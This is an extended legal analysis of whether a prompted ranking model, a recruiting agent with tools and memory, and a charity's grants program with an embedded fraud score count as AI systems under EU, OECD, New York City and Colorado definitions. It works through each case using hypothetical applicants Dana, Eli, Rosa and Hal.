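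Ranking applicants with a prompted model takes far less computation than these thresholds. In the data that Chekin and colleagues collected, the median vacancy was 503 tokens long and the median CV 1,321, so reading one vacancy and 20 CVs means processing about 27,000 tokens. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token needs roughly two operations per weight for each token, or about 5 × 10¹⁵ in total. The recruiter would have to repeat the ranking nearly 20 billion times to reach 10²⁶ operations, and even then the total would not count because these operations run a model instead of training one. A prompt optimiser may run thousands of rankings, but it doesn't train the model either.

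Fine-tuning changes the weights, but an employer would be unlikely to reach the EU threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train, that is over 3 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than anyone needs to fine-tune it on one employer's past hires.

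It makes sense to give these duties to the developer, who controls the training and can test the model for dangerous capabilities before anybody uses it. But the developer usually can't know that a recruiter in Lyon will ask it to rank Dana and Eli. The EU regulates that use through its rules on high-risk systems. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, someone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. An employer that sets up an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants, even just by writing a prompt, could therefore be responsible for the system's risk management and technical documentation from December 2027.

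## An agent that uses tools and keeps a memory

An employer that uses a model to rank applicants can also let an agent act on the ranking. The output may then be a calendar entry or an e-mail instead of a score, and software from several firms may have contributed to it.

Suppose a company wants to hire a salesperson. It tells an agent to interview the most promising people and turn down the other applicants. Its database holds 300 applications for this job, along with old CVs from people who once applied for something else. The agent takes five steps:

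1. The language model writes a database query for people with three years in "sales". The database returns 90 of the applicants and 30 people from the old CVs.
2. The agent sends these 120 CVs to another firm's scoring service, which returns a number for each.
3. The model adds to a notes file, which ordinary code loads into the prompt at the start of every search. The hiring manager turned down three people from call centres last month, so the new note reads "prefer field sales".
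4. The model reads the top-scoring CVs and books interviews with six applicants and two people from the old CVs.
5. The agent e-mails rejections to the other 294 applicants.

Dana is one of the 294. The query searched for "sales", but her CV uses the term "account management", so the scoring service never received her CV. The same happened to 209 other applicants.

The table applies the definitions to each step as if it were a separate product.

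| Step | Output and its source | New York City's wording | OECD and EU definitions | Colorado's act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Query from the language model; list from the database | Arguable | Met by the model, probably not by the database | Met, unless the database exemption applies |
| Scoring | Number from the other firm's model | Met if a computer set its weights | Probably met | Met |
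| Notes | Text from the language model | Doubtful | Met | Met if the notes guide a later decision |
| Booking | Request from the language model; entry from the calendar software | Doubtful | Met | Met if the agent also chose whom to book |
| Rejection | Request from the language model; e-mail from the mail software | Arguable | Met | Met |

### Is the agent an AI system?

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page on its AI Act help desk, is the closest thing the EU has to an official answer. It says agents are "not a separate category of AI under the AI Act", but the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are "sufficient to cover" them. The Commission describes these views as "only preliminary". The law firm ECIJA reported an update to the page in May 2026, in a note titled *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are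 subject to RIA*.

The Commission reasons that an agent is a system because it typically contains a general-purpose model and usually has an interface. This explains why an agent is more than a model, but not why it is AI, since payroll software also has an interface. The recruiting agent is AI because its language model derived its method from data.

The Commission also says there is broad agreement that an agent must be able to process input from its environment and act on that input. Because a thermostat can do this too, the Commission's conclusion doesn't follow for everything that fits the description, though it holds for agents built on language models.

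Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an agent satisfies every element of Article 3(1). Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) say in *Regulating AI Agents* only that most agents can be considered AI systems. The difference comes mainly from what they count as an agent. Nannini and colleagues require a system that breaks a goal into smaller tasks and adjusts its plan as results come in, which excludes simple scripts. "Most" is safer for a lawyer, since companies also use "agent" for software that moves data between programs by following rules a person wrote.

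Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*, reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, put the emphasis slightly differently. Her description of agents as covered mainly as general-purpose AI systems suits an agent sold for any office task better than one built only for recruitment, even if both use the same model.

### When the output is an action

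A booked interview can count as an output under the OECD and EU definitions, even though it doesn't look like a prediction. Their lists of outputs only give examples, and those examples include decisions. Choosing whom to interview is a decision, even if the only record of it is a calendar entry.

The definitions also refer to outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". Nannini and colleagues read this phrase as capturing what separates agents from models that only produce text, which is that agents can change something outside themselves. The European Commission's guidelines on the definition support this reading. They describe AI systems as "not passive" and count effects on data flows and other software as influence. In February 2026, the OECD working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* compared existing definitions of agents with the OECD's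 definition of AI. All 18 sources in the comparison mentioned outputs, typically as actions, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

New York City's rule is harder to apply because it covers only tools that produce a "simplified output", meaning a prediction or classification in a form such as a score, tag or ranking. An employer could argue that its agent only sends e-mails and shows nobody a score.

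The argument is weak because the agent sorts applicants into two groups when it invites six and rejects 294, and "rejected" is effectively a tag. An auditor could use the calendar alone to calculate how often the agent selects men and women. The city's enforcement department already expects an audit of a tool that screens CVs and schedules interviews. If hiding the score exempted a tool from the rule, a vendor could avoid the rule by removing the score column from the screen.

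The rule wouldn't help the 30 people from the old CVs, though, because they didn't apply for this job.

### Where the system ends

The legal "system" could be the language model alone. It could be the loop, which adds the instructions, the notes file and the code that carries out the model's requests. Or it could be the loop together with the outside database and scoring service.

The EU's AI Act regulates models and systems separately, so considering only the model is too narrow. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent built on another company's model creates two regulated objects, and different companies may be responsible for them. The language model's developer has duties for the model, and the recruiting agent's provider has duties for the system.

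Whether to include the outside tools is harder to decide. The database that left out Dana only filters records, which the Commission treats as basic data processing, and Colorado exempts databases by name. The employer could therefore say that ordinary software excluded her. But the language model set the filter. If the database were assessed separately from the model, neither assessment would cover the choice of filter that lost Dana an interview.

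The European Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems treat several AI systems as a single system if they form part of a larger one and their "joint outputs materially influence an individual decision". The stated aim is to stop companies from avoiding the rules by splitting a product into parts. The draft applies the same principle to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

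The draft is less helpful for deciding who is responsible for the combination. Under the Act, a company that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name is a provider, so an employer that built the recruiting agent is the agent's provider. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that the Act has "no clear framework" for attributing liability for what a system does when a company has taken someone else's open-weight model, wrapped it in a loop and connected it to a live database.

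Their objection is stronger when an agent picks its own tools. Suppose the model finds a cheaper scoring service on the web and switches to it. The combined system has then changed without anyone at the company deciding to change it. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the Act rests on a tacit assumption that systems "can be meaningfully bounded at deployment". An employer can make that assumption hold by restricting the agent to a fixed list of tools. Nannini and colleagues say a provider's basic task is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. Nobody can complete such an inventory for an agent that is free to add tools.

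### Influence spread over several steps

An audit of one component can miss most of the problem. Suppose 150 men and 150 women applied for the sales job, and that the agent treated them as follows:

| | Men | Women | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the search | 54 of 150 (36%) | 36 of 150 (24%) | 0.67 |
| Interviewed, out of those found | 4 of 54 (7.4%) | 2 of 36 (5.6%) | 0.75 |
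| Interviewed, out of all applicants | 4 of 150 (2.7%) | 2 of 150 (1.3%) | 0.50 |

An auditor who looked only at what happened after the search would get a ratio of 0.75, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.67 × 0.75, or 0.50. Six interviews are too few to prove anything about a real agent, so an auditor would have to combine data from many vacancies. The ratios multiply in the same way with larger numbers.

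Treating each component separately also makes tests of influence hard to apply. In New York City, the scoring firm could argue that the language model also used the CV and the notes, and that the firm's score counted no more than they did. No person decided how much each input counted, and the model's own explanation is weak evidence of it.

The question is much easier if the tool is the whole loop, and the statute's phrase "computational process" is broad enough to support that reading. The employer then relied solely on the agent's output when it rejected the 294, because no person considered anything else. The rejections should also meet Colorado's test of material influence, and California's privacy rules should cover them because no human took part.

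An agent's notes are hard to classify under Colorado law. The note "Prefer field sales" came from personal data about earlier candidates and now guides decisions about new ones, so it seems to meet the definition of automated decision-making technology (ADMT). But the presumption of material influence applies to something like a rank or score about a person, and the note isn't about any particular person. To show material influence, a rejected applicant would have to rely on the agent's later outputs or prove the note's effect some other way.

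### Does writing notes count as learning?

Eli, who has worked in a call centre, might have got an interview in March. In April the agent reads its new note and writes a narrower query that excludes him. His CV, the employer's instructions and the language model's weights have not changed.

Recital 12 of the EU AI Act describes adaptiveness as "self-learning capabilities" that let a system's behaviour change while in use. Nannini and colleagues say this covers in-context learning, accumulating memory and adjusting in response to feedback. The Commission's test, in its guidelines on the definition, is that an adapted system may produce different results from the previous one "for the same inputs".

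Whether the agent passes depends on what counts as an input. Write *f* for the calculation that the model's fixed weights perform:

March result = *f*(Eli's CV, March notes)
April result = *f*(Eli's CV, April notes)

The calculation *f* never changes. If the notes are an input, the agent received different inputs in April and has adapted no more than a calculator given new numbers. If the notes are part of the system, the system produced a different result from the same CV. The second view fits this agent better, because the agent wrote the notes itself and the employer never supplies them.

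Storing information isn't always learning. A note that Dana prefers mornings changes what the agent does next, but in the same way as an entry in an appointment book. The note "Prefer field sales" is different because the model generalized from three cases. The Commission describes self-learning as automatically learning, finding new patterns or identifying relationships beyond the original training, and the second note fits that description fairly well. The Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency separates storing information from learning in its definition of an agent, which "maintains or updates an internal state" and may also "learn from feedback when permitted".

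In-context learning without a memory is a weaker example of adaptiveness. If a recruiter pastes three examples into a prompt and they aren't saved, the system is the same the next day. Dherin and colleagues found that a prompt acts like a temporary change in weights, which gives Nannini and colleagues some support, but if every response to a prompt counted, every chatbot would be adaptive. An agent that reloads its notes at every run is a much stronger example, because the effect lasts.

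Osmond and Jego are sceptical of how lawmakers write about learning and memory, and list a "learning-and-memory myth" among four recurring faults in definitions of agents. However, their own proposed definition describes an agent as "adapting its behaviour based on human feedback".

None of this affects whether the recruiting agent is an AI system, since adaptiveness is optional under Article 3(1), but it matters more for the duties the Act imposes. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release to limit the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs. The agent's note could cause this problem by turning three rejections into a standing rule. Once the agent stops interviewing people from call centres, the manager never meets a good candidate from one, so the agent gets no evidence that would correct the note.

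Learning can also affect whether the provider has to assess the system again. The Act treats a change as a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. A provider therefore has good reason to document in advance what the agent may learn and within what limits.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. That is reasonable, but a text file is one of the easier kinds of memory to trace. The employer can date each note, keep old versions, and delete the note "prefer field sales" to see whether Eli comes back. Tracing a change in behaviour would be much harder with a retrained model.

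The notes might even help an agent meet New York City's test of computer-set weights. If the employer told the agent to learn from the manager's choices so that its picks match them better, the note "prefer field sales" is close to a sentence that a prompt optimiser might find. But nothing measured the agent's error, so the optimiser is still the clearer case.

### Why an AI system may not be high-risk

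The recruiting agent's language model and loop could also be used to arrange business trips. The agent would be an AI system in both jobs, but in the European Commission's draft examples, an ordinary travel-planning tool doesn't fall within the high-risk employment category. The high-risk classification depends on the system's "intended purpose", which the Commission determines from the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation.

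The Commission's examples for recruitment match several of the agent's steps. A tool is high-risk if it searches job boards and CV databases and produces a shortlist, or if it scores applicants' answers to decide who gets an interview. Software that only arranges interview times is exempt because it performs a "narrow procedural task". Software that sends applicants a personalised acknowledgement is also exempt.

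Those exemptions may not cover the agent's calendar and e-mail functions. Under the draft, a procedural function keeps its exemption only if it is "genuinely separable" and doesn't structure or feed outputs that materially influence the case. A scheduling tool that gets eight names from a recruiter would qualify, but the agent's booking step wouldn't, because the agent chooses the names as it books them. An exemption for the notes would also be difficult to claim, because labelling data "useful" or "less useful" is unlikely to count as procedural.

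In any case, the exemptions aren't available to a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate things such as their likely performance at work. The recruiting agent's work is almost entirely profiling, so it isn't exempt.

According to the European Commission's draft, human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, so an agent that waits for a recruiter to approve every rejection is still high-risk. In California, however, the recruiter could take the same agent outside the privacy rules by properly reviewing each case.

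Providers of general-purpose agents may never mention hiring. Gardhouse and colleagues note that it was unsettled whether a provider could avoid the high-risk category by describing its agent's purpose in other terms. The European Commission's draft general principles would mostly prevent this. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. Excluding hiring in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising shows the agent sorting CVs.

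This is a sensible rule, but it encourages providers to label all their systems "not for recruitment". An employer that uses such an agent for hiring anyway can become the provider of a high-risk system. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the 2026 amendments require the original provider to help by supplying documentation, known limitations and technical access. But this duty doesn't apply if the original provider "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. The employer could then have to meet all of a provider's duties with little of the information it needs to do so.

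The Act's transparency rules can apply to an agent even if it isn't high-risk. The Commission mentions these rules in its answer on agents, and they cover systems intended to interact with people. If the agent e-mails back and forth with candidates to find a time, it generally has to be clear to them that they are dealing with AI. This requirement doesn't arise for a ranking tool that only a recruiter sees. The Commission also says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can decide whether it is classified as a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

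### Definitions of agents, new and old

Osmond and Jego report that no binding definition of agentic AI has yet been widely adopted in the main laws and treaties. Their March 2026 survey covers eleven frameworks, none of them a US state law, so it is better evidence about international and national policy than about the states. That July, the EU mentioned agentic AI in the Act's new Annex XIV but did not define it in Article 3.

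The OECD now has wording that lawmakers could copy. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an OECD post on its February paper, defines AI agents as systems that "perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy". They use tools as needed to achieve goals and adapt to changing inputs and contexts. "Agentic AI" generally means several coordinated agents that divide up tasks and pursue complex objectives over longer periods.

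Under this wording, the recruiting agent is an AI agent but probably not agentic AI. That distinction would be a poor test of whether a hiring law applies, though it may be useful to engineers. Osmond and Jego criticise the EU's data protection supervisor for drawing a similar distinction, arguing that a single model with tools and a loop is already agentic. They are right about the risk, since a single agent rejected 294 people.

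Their objection to the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" is less persuasive. In their view, autonomy has no levels because it is a structural change from a single run of a model to a continuous loop. But the Commission uses autonomy to mean independence from human involvement, which comes in degrees. The same loop can wait for approval before sending each e-mail or send them all without approval.

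American law has used an older term, "electronic agent", since 1999. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines it as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses independently to start an action or respond to electronic records, "without review or action by an individual". The definition doesn't require learning, inference or prediction, so the personnel manager's hand-written program would qualify if it placed orders by itself.

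The term exists to settle questions about contracts. Under the model law, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. If the recruiting agent orders 120 scores from the scoring service's website at a fixed price each, the employer can't refuse to pay just because nobody there saw the order. Dana's rejection isn't a contract, and the model law doesn't require the employer to treat applicants fairly.

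Its test of human review is still useful for comparison. PPC Land reports that the OECD paper describes four levels of freedom to act, which the laws treat differently.

| What the recruiting agent may do | High-risk in the EU | California's privacy rules | Electronic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend, while a person decides | Yes | Not covered if a qualified person reviews each case | No |
| Act once a person approves | Yes | Not covered if a qualified person reviews each case | Probably not |
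| Act unless a person stops it | Yes | Covered unless a qualified person reviews each case | Yes |
| Act alone | Yes | Covered | Yes |

The 1999 model law's drafters assumed that an electronic agent could work only within its preset programming. Their official comment nevertheless anticipated programs that would learn from experience and change their own instructions, and suggested that courts could interpret the definition to include them. An agent that writes "prefer field sales" in a file and follows that instruction the next month is close to the kind of program the comment describes.

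## A hand-coded program with a learned component inside

In the recruiting agent, a learned model controlled the process and called ordinary software. Much office software works the other way round, with a hand-written program calling a learned model to get a number.

Suppose a charity pays heating grants on a government's behalf and receives 1,000 applications. Its programmers wrote rules that refuse households with incomes over $40,000 and pay returning applicants whose details have not changed. These rules settle 900 applications. The program sends the other 100 to a fraud model trained on past cases. The program then refuses the 15 applicants who score above 0.8 and pays the other 85.

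The fraud model is a logistic regression with two inputs:

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = −2 + 1.5 × changes of address + 0.9 × missing documents

Rosa moved twice last year and left out one document. Her z is 1.9 and her score is 0.87, so she gets no grant.

### The program, the score or both

None of the definitions sets a minimum share of cases, and the score alone decided Rosa's application. It therefore wouldn't help the charity much to point out that the learned part processed only a tenth of the applications and refused only 15 people.

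In the EU, the scoring model very probably counts as AI in its own right. The European Commission gives fraud detection systems "trained on labelled transaction data" as an example of AI, and recital 12 says an AI system can be a component of a product. The Commission's exclusion for logistic regression would be a weak defence for the charity, because the model's output is a judgement about a person.

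It is harder to say whether the whole program is an AI system too. Recital 12 excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons". The charity would argue that its staff wrote every rule, including "refuse if the score is above 0.8", and that the score is only a fact the rules use, like an income.

Putting the formula into the rule shows what is wrong with this. A score of 0.8 means odds of four to one, so z has to exceed ln 4, or about 1.39. The program therefore refuses an applicant if:

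1.5 × changes of address + 0.9 × missing documents > 3.39

Staff set the 0.8 cut-off, but the weights of 1.5 and 0.9 were fitted by computer. If staff lowered the cut-off to 0.75, the program would also refuse people with one change of address and two missing documents. Staff control how strict the program is, but the fitted weights determine who else it refuses as it gets stricter. People did not "solely" define that rule, so the program as a whole can't safely rely on the exclusion. Without the word "solely", the charity would have a decent argument that the program is "based on" human rules, since it consists almost entirely of them.

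Falling outside the exclusion doesn't make the program AI, because Article 3(1) still requires it to infer. The fraud model that refused Rosa does infer. It never ran on the 900 other applications, and for those the text can be read in two ways. If the whole program is one high-risk system, a family refused for earning too much may have a right to an explanation under Article 86. If the written rules are a separate system, only the people the fraud model helped to refuse have that right.

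The separate reading is defensible for the 900 but not for Rosa, because the cut-off means nothing without the score. The advice to judge a credit scorecard's whole workflow also applies to her case. A regulator might still prefer to treat the program as one system if the charity bought it as one product. That would add little work for explanations, since "your income is over $40,000" is easy to write, but more for the technical documentation.

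### Why the weather model is different

The weather program that the European Commission excludes from the definition is also mostly hand-written, with learned parameters "that are then fed into the established physics models". The charity could describe its fraud score in almost the same words, as an estimated number that it feeds into established rules.

Without its learned part, the forecaster could calculate the clouds by a slower method and get much the same forecast. The Commission says such models speed up a task "while maintaining performance". By contrast, if the charity removed the fraud model, its program would have no other calculation that could settle Rosa's application.

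A system's complexity doesn't determine whether it meets the definition of AI. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) notes that a system can fall outside the definition even when it models a complex process, such as the atmosphere. The charity's model is far simpler, with two inputs, but there is a stronger case for calling it AI.

The satellite example helps the charity more, because its learned model helps allocate bandwidth, much as the fraud model helps allocate money. The Commission relies partly on the model "having similar performance to established methods in the field". If caseworkers had used a checklist for years and caught as many frauds with it, the charity could quote that phrase. But the Commission's fraud-detection example is closer to the facts, and it counts against the charity. The guidelines do not expressly limit the satellite exclusion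 to decisions that aren't about people, so the point remains arguable.

A different learned component would fit the weather example well. Suppose the full income calculation takes several minutes per household, and the charity trains a model to return nearly the same figure immediately. The model only speeds up a calculation that people defined. However, if the model's figure is $50 too high for a household earning $39,980, the program refuses a grant that the household should get. A forecast with a similarly small error is still useful, but here the error can change the decision for a household near the fixed income limit. The charity should therefore run the full calculation for those households, whatever the guidelines allow.

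### Colorado's exception for fraud prevention

Colorado's act could produce nearly the opposite result. It applies to decisions about public benefits, and Zweifel-Keegan notes that it covers nonprofits, so the charity's case doesn't raise the question of whether a state agency is "doing business" in Colorado. The act covers the income rule even though people wrote it, as in the attorney general's example of a charity-style grant with a $75,000 limit.

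It is less certain that Colorado's act covers Rosa's refusal, because under the act a consequential decision does not include "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention". If refusing her is one of those activities, the act gives her no rights, even though software alone decided her case. The act would then cover the hand-written part of the program but exempt the learned part.

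The broad words "activities relating to" support the charity's reading, but the exception's examples are identity verification, consumer identification, monitoring and reporting controls, which are all ways of checking people rather than deciding who gets a benefit. Under another section, companies need not make disclosures that would compromise fraud-prevention programmes required by law. That protection would be largely unnecessary if every use of fraud software were already outside the act. The charity's reading would also give vendors a reason to rename a "risk score" a "fraud score".

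The narrower reading is better. Under it, the exception covers the checking, but the act still applies to the decision to refuse a grant. A court could disagree, because legislators sometimes protect the same thing twice.

If the act does apply, Rosa could learn a good deal. Under the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an organisation that refuses someone mainly because of a risk score must disclose the score and the personal data behind it. It must also disclose any factor that led to an automatic denial, such as a credit score of 580 in the department's example.

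Colorado's act also treats a company as a "developer" if it makes a component that it designs or markets for use in covered technology. A firm that sells fraud models for benefits decisions therefore has a developer's duties even if its model only outputs a number. A component maker has no such duties if someone builds its component into covered technology without the maker's "actual knowledge". The August draft adds the "midstream developer", which builds other companies' covered technology into its own product. In the draft's example, a company that sells an application containing other firms' language models has to collect those firms' documentation and pass it on to customers.

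### One factor among ten, a queue and a form reader

The fraud model could have a smaller role. New York City's law doesn't regulate grants, so the table applies its wording as if the same program screened people for jobs.

| What the learned part does | EU definition | New York City's wording | Colorado's act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyone above 0.8 | Very probably met | Met | Covered, unless the fraud exception applies |
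| Supplies one of ten equal factors | Very probably met | Not met if the score is the tool; arguably met if the program is | Depends on the score's effect |
| Orders the queue | Very probably met | Probably not met if people review everyone fully | Depends on whether the order changes results |
| Reads scanned forms | Met by the form reader | Not met | Reader probably exempt; written rules still covered |

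The EU column barely changes, because the definition doesn't depend on how much anyone relies on the output. Reliance can still affect whether the system is high-risk.

#### Ten equal factors

An article in the National Law Review reads New York City's rule as likely to cover a tool only if its output is the most significant factor or the only one. A firm could take the hint and give an applicant up to ten points for each of ten factors. Nine of the factors are things the written rules have already checked, such as living in the right area, so all 100 remaining applicants get 90 points. The tenth factor is worth 10 × (1 − fraud score), and the program refuses anyone with a total below 92:

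90 + 10 × (1 − fraud score) < 92

This has the same effect as refusing everyone with a fraud score above 0.8. Rosa gets 91.3 points but is refused a grant, as are the same 14 other people. Yet the fraud score's nominal weight is only a tenth of the total, no more than any other factor's.

A New York regulator could answer that the simplified output is the total, not the fraud score. The employer relies solely on the total, and a computer "at least in part" set the importance of its inputs. That is a fair reading of the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's rule, and it fits the view that merely adding up a model's scores in a formula doesn't take them outside the definition. A vendor would reply that the "criteria" are the ten factors its customers can see.

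Colorado's wording is harder to evade with this redesign. The act requires that an output "affects the outcome", and here only the score does. The firm could cite the Colorado Department of Law's Standard 2 and argue that the other 90 points, which everyone receives, played "a significantly larger role" than the score's ten. But those points can't explain why one person got a grant and another didn't, so "role" should mean effect on the result.

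#### Ordering the queue

Suppose instead that caseworkers decide all 100 applications and the fraud score only moves the riskiest to the back of the queue. If everyone eventually gets the same review, the score delays Rosa's decision by a few weeks, but if the fund runs out after 90 grants, it may keep her from getting one.

Colorado exempts "administrative routing" and "workflow management", but only where they do not materially influence eligibility or access. A program that orders the queue for a fund that can run out shouldn't qualify for the exemption, because an applicant's place in the queue can determine whether any money is left for them.

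SIFMA (2026), a trade group for the securities industry, asked Colorado to recognise that "automated out-sorting for human review" does not materially influence a decision. Out-sorting means software pulls some cases out of the normal process and sends them to a person. The result can depend on whose case the software selects, even though a human then looks at the evidence.

Say the program pays the 85 low-scoring applicants automatically and a caseworker checks the other 15. A fifth of the people in each group forgot to sign the form, which is a valid reason for refusal and has nothing to do with the score. The caseworker refuses three people, while the program pays 17 who made the same mistake. The three would have been paid if their scores had been lower. SIFMA's request makes sense if people also review the cases that stay in the normal process, because otherwise the score changes who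 gets refused.

#### Reading forms

New York City's rule excludes tools that translate or transcribe text, and gives converting a CV from a PDF as an example. This exclusion fits a model that only turns scanned forms into text.

A model that only reads forms can still do harm. If Hal writes that he earns $31,000 and the model reads the 3 as an 8, the income rule disqualifies him and he loses the grant, even though the model made no assessment of him. Colorado exempts narrow data-processing tasks that neither generate an inference about a consumer nor materially influence the decision. In a sense, reading a form influences every decision based on it, so the exemption would be useless if it didn't include ordinary copying. Even if the model is exempt, Hal has the right to correct the wrong data because the written income rule is covered.

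In the EU, a character reader trained on labelled images is an AI system, and a literal reading of "solely" might make the whole grants program one too. That reading is too broad, because it would also cover any payroll program with a scanner attached. A typist could replace the character reader without changing any of the program's rules, but replacing the fraud model would change how the charity judges people. That difference is a sensible place to draw the line, and it resembles the Commission's draft test of whether a function is "genuinely separable", though the definition itself contains no such test.

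### When a language model writes the rules

The charity could also drop the fraud model and ask a language model to write the grants program. The result is ordinary code with fixed rules. Staff approve it, and no model runs afterwards. The Commission's guidelines on the definition don't discuss AI-written code, so whether the program meets the definition has to be judged from their general wording. The answer depends on what the language model contributed.

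| What the language model did | Did people "solely" define the rules? | New York City's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Turned the charity's written policy into code | Yes, on a sensible reading | Not met |
| Made up the rules from a general request | Disputed | Doubtful |
| Tested rules on past cases and kept the most accurate | No | Probably met |

If the $40,000 figure is already in the charity's policy and the model only writes the line of code that checks it, people defined the rule. Compilers also translate programmers' code into instructions for a processor, and nobody thinks they help to set the policy. The European Commission's description of basic data processing rules out "reasoning" at any stage of a system's life, and a language model arguably reasons when it writes code. Taken literally, this would deny the exclusion to every program written with an AI assistant. It makes more sense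 to ask where the content of the rules came from.

The middle case is much less clear. Staff ask the model for "fair rules for heating grants", it proposes the $40,000 limit and an allowance for each child, and they read and approve the rules. The charity can argue that the staff defined the rules by deciding on them, as a minister makes regulations that officials have drafted. But "solely" is hard to apply to a number that no person came up with. The quality of the review ought to matter. If a committee debated the limit and kept it, the limit is fairly the committee's own, but it is hard to call the limit someone's own if they just clicked "approve" on 4,000 lines of code.

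Even if the exclusion does not apply, the finished program must infer something to be an AI system. The charity would argue that only the language model, a separate system, inferred anything. That argument would also exclude a fitted decision tree, because the software that fits the tree is separate from the tree itself, yet the Commission counts what happens in the building phase. Recital 12 refers to deriving "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". The new program is an algorithm, and the request was an input. The wording therefore arguably supports coverage more than one might expect, although it would be odd for rules to become AI because a language model suggested them.

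In the last case, the charity gives the language model 100 old applications, including 15 known frauds, and asks for rules that find the frauds. The model's first set of rules catches nine. The model adds a condition and keeps it because the rules now catch 12 without flagging more honest applicants. This is learning from data, even though the result is a page of "if" statements. In New York City's terms, a computer identified the inputs and their importance to improve accuracy, as with the optimised hiring prompt. The statute's words "derived from" cover the rules even though the rules are now fixed.

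New York's wording on accuracy is the main obstacle for the middle case. The computer chose the inputs, but nobody had it predict anything or tested whether it could.

Colorado's act would treat all three versions alike, because each determines who gets a grant. Authorship could matter only in borderline cases. For example, a spreadsheet loses its exemption if it "uses" a large language model, but it doesn't naturally fit that description just because a language model wrote its formulas.

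### Copying out the model

A firm can also remove a learned model and keep its decisions. The fraud model's two inputs are whole numbers, so staff could work out every answer in advance and type in these rules:

- no change of address: refuse if four or more documents are missing;
- one change: refuse if three or more are missing;
- two changes: refuse if any are missing;
- three or more changes: always refuse.

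The list rejects exactly the same people as the model, including Rosa. The charity can then delete the model and show an inspector four rules that look like ones a caseworker would write.

The EU and New York City definitions both cover such a list, provided the inspector learns how it was made. Under the Commission's building-phase reading, the rules still came from data, and a person who copies out a computer's answers hasn't "solely" defined them. In New York, the words "derived from" and "at least in part" lead to the same result. A definition limited to systems that run a model when someone applies would not cover the list. But applying the EU and New York definitions requires the development files, because without them nobody could tell the list from one that a caseworker wrote from experience. Colorado's definition can be applied without the files, because the list affects the outcome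 whoever wrote it.

The weak points of Colorado's law are its exceptions, and Crenshaw's request for the US Chamber of Commerce to exempt "deterministic" if-then tools would have added another. "Refuse if the score is above 0.8" is an if-then rule with a cut-off that a person set in advance. The fraud model that produces the score is also deterministic, since the same application always gets the same score. A vendor could therefore have used an exemption meant for income checks to exempt a learned score from the law.

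The department's August notice was worded more carefully. Under its Standard 1, a fixed cut-off helped the company only if it was one of the "other" factors in the decision, so a cut-off applied to the software's own score did not count. An exemption for if-then tools would need a similar limit, perhaps covering only criteria defined entirely by people.
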